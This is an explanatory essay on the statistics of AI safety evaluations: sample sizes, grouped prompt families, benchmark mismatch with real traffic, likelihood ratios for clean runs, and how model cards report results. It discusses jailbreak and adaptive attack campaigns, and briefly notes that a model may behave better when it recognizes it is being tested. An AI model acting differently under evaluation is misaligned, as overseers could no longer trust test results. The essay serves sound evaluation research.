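Testing one prompt per family requires the fewest prompts in total. Going from one to three prompts per family reduces the number of families needed by 257 but adds 425 prompts to the total. Going from five to ten reduces the number of families by only nine and adds 1,450 prompts, because if a family contains a failure, the first few prompts usually reveal it.

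The best number of prompts per family depends on what a new family costs. If the prompts are already in a bank, the main cost is running and scoring them, and one per family is cheapest. If someone has to write each new request by hand and software can reword it, a new family may cost much more than an extra wording. When adding a family costs as much as running one prompt, using one or two prompts per family costs about the same in total. Three becomes the best choice when a family costs about four times as much as a prompt, and five when it costs about 24 times as much.

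Using several prompts per family also helps compensate for a weak scorer. With one prompt per family, the 76% scorer raises the requirement from 598 families to 787. With ten prompts, the requirement rises only from 299 to 301, because the scorer has several chances to detect a vulnerable family, provided that its misses are random. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, which covers 14 animal diseases in India, makes this kind of correction for imperfect diagnostic tests and also adjusts for the limited number of villages and of animals in each village.

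The second adjustment can save a lot of work in a small bank. In a bank of 1,000 families of ten prompts, with ten vulnerable families and five failing prompts in each, about 520 families are enough at one prompt each, 280 at three and 260 at ten. A small bank may also have too few families. If only 10% of the prompts in a vulnerable family fail, the formula gives 2,995 families at one prompt each, so a tester with only 1,000 would have to take several prompts from each.

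Travel costs push veterinary surveys toward fewer herds. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that testing nine animals in each of 62 herds, or 558 animals in total, would detect the virus if 5% of herds were infected and 30% of the animals in each infected herd carried it. Testing one animal in each of 199 herds would give the same confidence with only 199 tests, but vets would have to visit more than three times as many farms. Most prompt tests have no equivalent of the farm visit, so there is less reason to test many prompts from each group.

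The design prevalence is an assumption that the planner makes before the test, and a clean result doesn't confirm it. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, on a disease of sheep and goats, illustrates this with a design prevalence of 10%. If the survey finds no cases, up to 10% of the population could still be infected. In the prompt example, if 0.5% of families are vulnerable instead of 1%, the plan with 598 prompts detects a failure only 78% of the time. It would also miss failures more often if fewer than half of the prompts in a vulnerable family caused the model to fail.

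Even official plans can confuse the two levels. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* sets out a survey of 3,000 deer and related animals, 30 from each of 100 areas. According to the plan, this can detect an overall prevalence of 0.1% with 95% confidence. That is correct if the 3,000 animals are independent, but if the infected animals are all in 1% of areas, with 10% of the animals there infected, the overall prevalence is still 0.1% and the survey would detect it only about 62% of the time. The plan's separate figures for each stage, 3% of areas and 10% of animals within them, give an overall prevalence three times as high. Even those figures assume that the sampled animals are typical, because the second stage uses a convenience sample, made up of whichever animals are easiest to get.

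According to Hund and colleagues, the ordinary binomial formula is adequate if a survey takes one person from each village, or if people in the same village are hardly more alike than people in different villages. Otherwise, even weak correlation can noticeably increase the sample size needed. In one of their designs, for telling 55% vaccination coverage from 70%, a simple random sample needs 71 people, while a sample with ten people per village and a ρ of about 0.04 or 0.05 needs 110.

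Neyman generally advised making the sampled units as small as practical. For a sample of 15% of a population, he thought 3,000 small units much safer than 30 large ones, and compared using the large units to staking £100 on one bet instead of spreading it over a hundred. A study of Polish workers followed this advice by dividing the country into 113 strata and drawing 1,621 of the 123,383 districts, each with about 250 people.

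### Inference from the draw or from a model

In Neyman's argument, each prompt's failure probability is a fixed fact about the bank. Chance enters only when the prompts are drawn and, for prompts whose answers vary, when the AI model generates an answer. Statisticians call this design-based inference. The alternative, model-based inference, treats the results as random and relies on a statistical model of the population to connect the tested prompts to the untested ones.

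Royall, a leading advocate of the model-based approach, explained it with data on 32 American hospitals. To estimate how many patients all hospitals discharged, a statistician adds up the sampled hospitals' figures and predicts the rest, for instance from how many beds each hospital has. The prediction is reasonable only if the other hospitals are like the sampled ones. It is questionable if the sampled hospitals are in the eastern United States and the others are in France. A model makes the meaning of "like" explicit, so people can examine it. According to *The Third Controversy*, Royall held that a sampling statistician's job was to build a realistic model and make all inferences through its parameters, and he mostly kept to that position.

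The model-based side has a good objection to relying on the random draw alone. A 95% guarantee describes all the samples the tester might have drawn, but the tester can see which one was drawn. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 prompts in the bank are in Hindi. A random sample of 520 has a 6.9% chance of including none of them. The 0.55% bound for the bank is still valid as a statement about the method, but a tester who notices the gap shouldn't use the result to reassure Hindi speakers. R. A. Fisher raised a related objection when Neyman presented the 1934 paper. According to Valliant (2025), Fisher thought randomization was good for designing a survey but not for analyzing the results. The tester can prevent this gap by making the Hindi prompts a stratum before the draw.

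The best-known reply to Royall came from Hansen, Madow and Tepping in 1983. They showed by simulation that a small error in the model could cause an important bias in the estimate (*The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, 2022). Rao adds that the danger is greatest in large samples. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias, so the interval can narrow around the wrong value. *Sample survey theory and methods* gives the same warning.

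For example, suppose a tester assumes that all ten wordings in a prompt family have the same failure rate, and runs only the plainest wording from each of 1,000 families. The plain wordings never fail, but the other nine fail 1% of the time, so the bank's true failure rate is 0.9%. The test finds no failures, and under the tester's model the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Testing 10,000 such families would lower the bound to 0.03%, but the true rate would still be 0.9%. If the tester had picked a random wording from each of the 1,000 families, the chance of finding no failures would have been about one in 8,000.

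Llewellyn and colleagues assumed equal rates when they estimated failure rates, and a tester could easily do the same after a run with no failures, because nothing in the results would contradict the assumption. For a never-fail claim, this is the strongest reason to prefer a random draw when a list of prompts exists.

Statistical models are still necessary when a random sample cannot be drawn or is too small. Rao considers them vital for estimates about small areas, where a national survey may have interviewed only a few people. Similarly, a random sample of the bank may include only two or three prompts on a rare topic, too few to support a claim about that topic without a model. Forecasts about prompt families outside the bank also need a model.

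A tester can combine the two approaches. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* proposes using Bayesian models, with the model and prior chosen so that the resulting intervals also perform well over repeated samples. This requires the model to include features of the sampling design, such as the strata and families. A tester could follow this advice by drawing families at random and then fitting the beta-binomial model. The random draw would protect against a biased choice of families, and the model would estimate how much information the extra prompts in each family add.

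### Treating test items as a sample

Psychologists had a similar argument about words. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized experimenters who tested many people on a few words and then made claims about language in general. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In a summary of his paper on the web page *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, he says the resulting claims are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

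Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, gives a recent case. Researchers emailed more than 250,000 people under names that suggested a Black or white sender, then compared the response rates. The experiment used only ten names. The researchers had repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, but Mitterer recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between names as well as between people.

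The same imbalance would be severe in a test of a language model. If 250,000 answers to ten randomly drawn prompts contain no failures, the average failure rate on those ten prompts is almost certainly below 0.0012%, but the upper bound on the rate across all the prompts they were drawn from is still 26%. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to language models in a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates variants of grade-school math problems. It warns that ignoring the differences between individual items can lead to broad claims based on a quirk of the sample.

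Clark's critics replied that experimenters often choose their words carefully to match across conditions in length, frequency and so on, rather than sampling them at random. Schuurman (2011) summarizes the reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that such matching greatly reduces the bias that worried Clark, so the ordinary analysis is enough when the words are well matched.

This is a fair defense of a comparison, but when one model is tested alone and doesn't fail, there is no second condition to compare it with, so an easy set of prompts makes the model look safer.

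Clark's remedy also assumes that the items were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller makes this assumption explicit for AI evaluations, supposing that a test's questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This lets the tester calculate an error margin, but nobody actually drew the questions that way. If the writers of a safety test preferred short, blunt requests, a mixed-effects model will measure how much those requests vary, but the interval will describe only short, blunt requests.

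### When the test and the users differ

The prompts in public safety benchmarks are rarely a random sample of what users send. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only 72 explicitly state which risks they cover.

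Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity between a benchmark prompt and a real query was 0.057 with TF-IDF and 0.055 with embeddings, about a third of the average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks. By two measures of the distance between whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from the real queries as from each other, so similar results on the two benchmarks are weak evidence about ordinary use.

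The similarity figures alone would prove little. Prompts about any narrow subject resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation, and these benchmarks are supposed to concentrate on harmful requests. Kaur also acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly shows ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send. Nobody outside the AI companies can check, because no large public collection of real attack prompts seems to exist. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

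The logical problem doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others, and that this kind makes up one in 100,000 prompts in the source used for the test but 99% of the prompts users send. A random test of 520 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, but the model will fail on 99% of users' prompts. Finding no failures on one distribution therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate on another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links them.

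One such assumption limits how different the two distributions can be. Let Q(x) be the probability of prompt x in the source of the test, P(x) its probability in use, and h(x) the chance that the model fails on it. If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test source, then

Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ k × Σ Q(x)h(x).

The left side is the failure rate in use, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in the test source. If 520 prompts drawn at random from that source produce no failures, the failure rate in use is at most k × 0.57%, or 5.7% when k is 10.

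This assumption fails if users send anything that the test source could never produce. Suppose such prompts make up 20% of use, and k is 10 for the rest. In the worst case, the model fails on all of that 20%, so the bound becomes 20% + 5.7% = 25.7%. More prompts from the same source can reduce the 5.7% but not the 20%.

More practically, Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of prompt is in real use. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk this implies. For example, if attack prompts make up 1% of traffic, testing 520 of them at random without a failure limits their contribution to the overall failure rate to 0.0057%. The other 99% of traffic needs its own test. Testing 520 random ordinary prompts without a failure would limit its contribution to about 0.57%.

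A developer with access to its own logs can avoid most of this by drawing test prompts from them at random. The result would apply only to the period the logs cover. Users change what they ask, especially after someone publishes a new way around a model's refusals. Extending a bound from last month's traffic to next month's therefore again relies on a statistical model.

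## Deciding what a clean run allows one to say

When a tester reports a clean run, readers usually want to know how much it should change their minds, as well as the upper bound on the failure rate. Kaur measures this change by comparing how likely the clean run would be under an unacceptable failure rate and under an acceptable one.

### The evidence in a clean run

Call the unacceptable rate p₁ and the acceptable rate p₀. For n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run at p₁ divided by the chance at p₀:

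Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n.

If Λ is 1, a clean run is equally likely under either rate, so it is no evidence either way. The further Λ falls below 1, the more the run favors the acceptable rate. Multiplying the odds before the test that the rate is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after it.

Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts with an unacceptable failure rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A model with the unacceptable rate has a 59% chance of a clean run, and a model with the acceptable rate has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances, Λ, is 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the unacceptable rate only from 50% to 44%. The same clean run is much better evidence about larger rates. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, and the reader would go from 50% to 7%.

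The acceptable rate in these examples is half the unacceptable one because, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Choosing a lower acceptable rate doesn't help a small test much. Even if p₀ is zero, so that the comparison is between failing once in 1,000 answers and never failing, Λ for 520 prompts is 0.59.

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, one failure in 520 gives a Λ of 1.54. A reader who started at even odds would then give the unacceptable rate a 61% probability, a larger shift than a clean run would have caused in the other direction. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure gives a Λ of 0.15 and still favors the acceptable rate, because a model with the unacceptable rate would fail about five times. So a developer who has to withdraw a never-fail claim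 after one failure may still have good evidence for a low failure rate.

The table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculates for each strength of claim, again with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable rate.

| What the clean run should achieve | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the rate is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
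| Put the 95% upper bound below the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The top row lists the rates a tester wants to rule out, which depend on how serious the harm is. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for rude jokes but far too high for help with weapons.

Kaur also derives how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that releasing an unacceptable model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is worthwhile once the odds that the model is unacceptable are 1/L or lower. If the odds before the test are O, the clean run has to bring Λ down to 1/(L × O). A regulator with even odds and an L of 100 needs the last row of the table, or 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1%. A developer who thinks the model is nine times as likely to be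 acceptable as unacceptable needs only 478. The two can agree on the result but disagree about whether it is enough, which is a good reason to publish Λ and let readers supply their own odds.

No feasible test is large enough for very rare failures. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds that a model has an unacceptable failure rate when that rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for these categories of failure and rely on other kinds of evidence. A stricter scoring rule can help because it counts borderline answers as failures, which raises the rate that the test has to detect, but the claim is then about that broader kind of failure.

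### What grouping does to these figures

The numbers in the table assume independent trials. In the earlier example of 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, a clean run would cut the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of 13.7 if the prompts were independent. Under the beta-binomial model, the factor drops to 2.1 with a within-family correlation ρ of 0.5, and to 1.3 with a ρ of 1. Cutting the odds tenfold would take 458 independent prompts, compared with 157 families (1,570 prompts) at a ρ of 0.5 and 458 families (4,580 prompts) at a ρ of 1.

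These calculations assume that both models have the same ρ, and the comparison can reverse if they differ. Suppose the unacceptable model fails on whole families while the acceptable one fails on scattered wordings. The unacceptable model then passes all 52 families 59% of the time, and the acceptable model passes all 520 prompts only 7.4% of the time. A clean run would be eight times as likely from the unacceptable model. An upper bound doesn't have this problem because it involves only one failure rate at a time, so a tester with grouped prompts should treat Λ as a supplement to the worst-case bound.

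### Concluding that a capability is absent

Claims that a model can't do something dangerous raise the same statistical problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat it as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold p₀ in advance, runs n independent trials, counts how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task, and asks whether the count is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below p₀. (Their p₀ is the rate to rule out, which is p₁ in Kaur's comparison.)

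When the count is zero, this test is equivalent to the 95% upper bound. It rejects a rate of 1% after 299 clean trials, the figure in the second row of the table. It needs no acceptable rate for comparison, but it gives a yes or no, while Kaur's ratio gives a degree. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

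They also offer a sequential test, which checks a likelihood ratio like Kaur's after every trial and stops once the ratio crosses a limit. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. For a threshold of 1%, though, a clean run still needs at least 299 trials. A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces 298 clean trials slightly more than 5% of the time, so any rule that stopped there would exceed its 5% error limit. The saving must be relative to larger tests that allow a few successes.

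Testing many capabilities at once also makes it more likely that at least one will look clean by luck. If a model's true failure rate is 1% in each of 16 areas, and the evaluator runs 299 independent trials in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one area will show no failures and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that its rate is below 1%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover, divides the 5% chance of error among the 16 areas, which raises the requirement to 574 trials in each. If the evaluator makes a claim only when all 16 areas are clean, 299 trials in each are enough, because an area with a 1% failure rate would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

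### Attack campaigns and positive controls

Kaur counts an adaptive attack campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. The attempts all depend on what the attacker knows, so an attacker who overlooks a weakness will miss it every time.

If ten separate attackers each make 100 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 26%. Counting the 1,000 attempts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.3%, but that figure would not apply to attackers or to ordinary users.

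One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. In an invented example of Kaur's, a skilled attacker makes an unacceptable model fail 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a campaign that finds nothing gives a Λ of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same Λ if the unacceptable model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the attacker also breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, Λ is only 0.67, and five campaigns that find nothing are weaker evidence than one in the first case. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for an acceptable model.

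The 90% figure needs evidence from a positive control, which is a model known to produce the behavior. The tester runs the same procedure on this model to measure how often the procedure produces and detects a failure. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The control also needs enough trials. If the procedure works on the control in three out of three trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 37%. With 20 out of 20, the bound rises to 86%.

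SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a comparison that works as a positive control. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, gave several versions of an OpenAI model a set of hazardous biology requests. A version without biological safeguards refused none of them, and versions with the full production safeguards refused them all. The requests can therefore elicit disallowed help, and the scoring can detect it. However, a test that catches a model that always complies may still miss one that rarely does. Kaur notes that the rate measured on a control also overstates how much evidence a clean run provides if the model under test behaves better because it recognizes the test.

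### A short reporting form

Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has 22 rows, including the likelihood ratio and the detection rate on a positive control. The ten rows below are enough to check a claim about a fixed list of prompts. In this invented example, a company tests whether its assistant writes phishing emails, using requests it has translated into seven languages.

| Item | Entry |
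|---|---|
| Claim and population | Share of disallowed answers to the 2,000 phishing requests in the company's bank, in seven languages |
| Selection method | 60 requests drawn at random, each tested in all seven languages |
| Prompts | 420 |
| Families | 60, one per request |
| Answers per prompt | 1 |
| Failures | 0, scored by a second model with published instructions |
| Source of ρ | Previous version of the assistant, which failed on 34 of the same prompts; estimate 0.3, upper limit 0.5 |
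| 95% upper bound under independence | 0.71% |
| 95% upper bound with grouping | 1.9%, for a ρ of 0.5 |
| Worst-case 95% upper bound | 4.9%, counting each family once |

The company could write:

> "We drew 60 phishing requests at random from our bank of 2,000 and tested each in seven languages. The assistant gave no disallowed answers. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on the bank is below 4.9%, or below 1.9% if translations are no more strongly related than they were for the previous version."

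It could not write:

> "Our assistant never writes phishing emails."

An assistant that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would have passed this test between 66% and 94% of the time, depending on how closely related the translations are. The second sentence also covers requests that aren't in the bank, attackers who keep trying, and every future use.

If only one number fits, it should be 4.9%, because that figure doesn't depend on the earlier model. The previous version's 34 failures also serve as a positive control.

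### Published disclosures against the form

Kaur's review of nine public disclosures found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate. More recent documents provide more information but still leave important rows of the form empty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer adds to each conversation. Without one, the model gave harmless answers to harmful requests 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points). With claude.ai's system prompt, it did so 99.53% of the time (± 0.08 points).

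The scores of 100% have no margin of error. On requests about suicide and self-harm, for example, the score rises from 99.30% (± 0.34) without the system prompt to 100% with it. A reader could easily mistake the missing margin for certainty. The child-safety score of 99.90% (± 0.15) has a related problem, since its range extends to 100.05%, which is above the maximum possible score.

The single-turn tables give no prompt counts, and readers can't work them out from the margins. If these were ordinary 95% margins for independent answers, the 94.67% would come from about 3,600 answers, and an earlier model's 96.34% (± 0.16) in the same table would come from about 53,000. The number of answers per prompt may have changed, or some margins may allow for grouping. Anthropic refers readers to a previous card for most of the method and doesn't say in its description of the test whether the prompts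 in the seven languages are translations of each other. If they are, the worst-case bound after a clean run is about seven times the bound for independent prompts.

The card's multi-turn test on influence operations has a much clearer structure, with ten conversations generated from each of 16 scenarios. If all 160 conversations went well, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.9% assuming independence and 17% counting each scenario once. The card's multi-turn child-safety tests provide something close to a positive control. The model behaved appropriately in 100% of conversations with the claude.ai system prompt but in only 84% without it, so the tests can detect failures.

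xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on "several thousand diverse violative prompts" in six languages, with no margin and no exact count. The prompts come from an earlier test, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company wrote a set of harmful queries and translated them into the other languages. A reader who sees only the newer card would probably count every prompt as a separate request.

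Suppose the set has 3,000 prompts, made from 500 requests in six languages. A clean run would give an upper bound of 0.1% under independence and 0.6% in the worst case. But a rate of 0.00 may not mean a clean run, because as many as 14 failures in 3,000 would also round to 0.00. With 14 failures, the upper bound would be about 0.7% even if all the prompts were independent. xAI writes only that the model refuses "almost all" harmful requests, which is a fair description of the result.

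OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more explicit about what its tests can support. A note added six days after publication says of the alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which were written by a separate attacker that played no part in generating the training data. It also warns that the error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent average traffic, which helps fill in the population row of the form. In its multi-turn attack tests, the model passes a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n.

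The card reports a score of 99.99% for resisting users who try to override higher-priority instructions. If each attempt either passes or fails, that score requires at least 6,667 attempts, since one failure in a smaller test would round to 99.98% or less. An automated attacker makes these attempts, and they may well resemble each other, so there could be far fewer distinct attacks than attempts.

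*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describe newer models that the two companies released in November 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also both scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. The scores come from HELM, a public set of benchmarks, and were collected on November 3, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. SimpleSafetyTests had 100 prompts when it was released. At that size, if each answer is scored as a pass or a failure, one failure would lower the score to 0.99, so 1.00 means there were no failures. With 100 independent prompts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, and any near-duplicates among the prompts would raise it.

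The same results show that a perfect score on one benchmark implies little about another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 on a set of human-written attacks but 0.65 on HarmBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92.

### What a small clean run is good for

People who run safety tests could reasonably reply that these statistics miss the purpose of many tests, which is to catch obvious problems quickly. Kaur has some sympathy with this and calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection. If a model fails on 8% of prompts, 36 independent prompts will reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. Grok-4 failed at about that rate in the HELM results, scoring 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests. A model with an 8% failure rate would pass all 100 prompts about once in 4,000 attempts if the prompts were independent. Even if they gave only as much information as 30 independent prompts, it would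 pass them all about 8% of the time, so the perfect scores are evidence that the other two models don't fail that often.

Small tests are also good at catching regressions, where a new version loses a safeguard the old one had. SecureBio found a serious one in GPT-6.2 Astra. With the external biology filters turned off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in one of SecureBio's tests, but an early version of Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. A test of just two independent requests would have missed the problem about once in 2,000 tries. Even if both requests always had the same outcome, the test would have missed it only 2.1% of the time.

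A regression test also needs less statistics, because a developer can limit the claim to a fixed bank of prompts and run all of them. OpenAI, for example, checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. A clean result supports the claim "none of the attacks on our list worked when we reran them", and neither random selection nor a value for ρ would strengthen it. Near-duplicates are even useful here, because after a developer fixes one wording of a harmful request, testing its paraphrases and translations is the best way to find out whether the fix covers only that wording.

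Small tests are much worse at showing that one model is safer than another. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A team can therefore use a small set to check a new version for obvious problems, but may be unable to tell whether it is safer than the old one.
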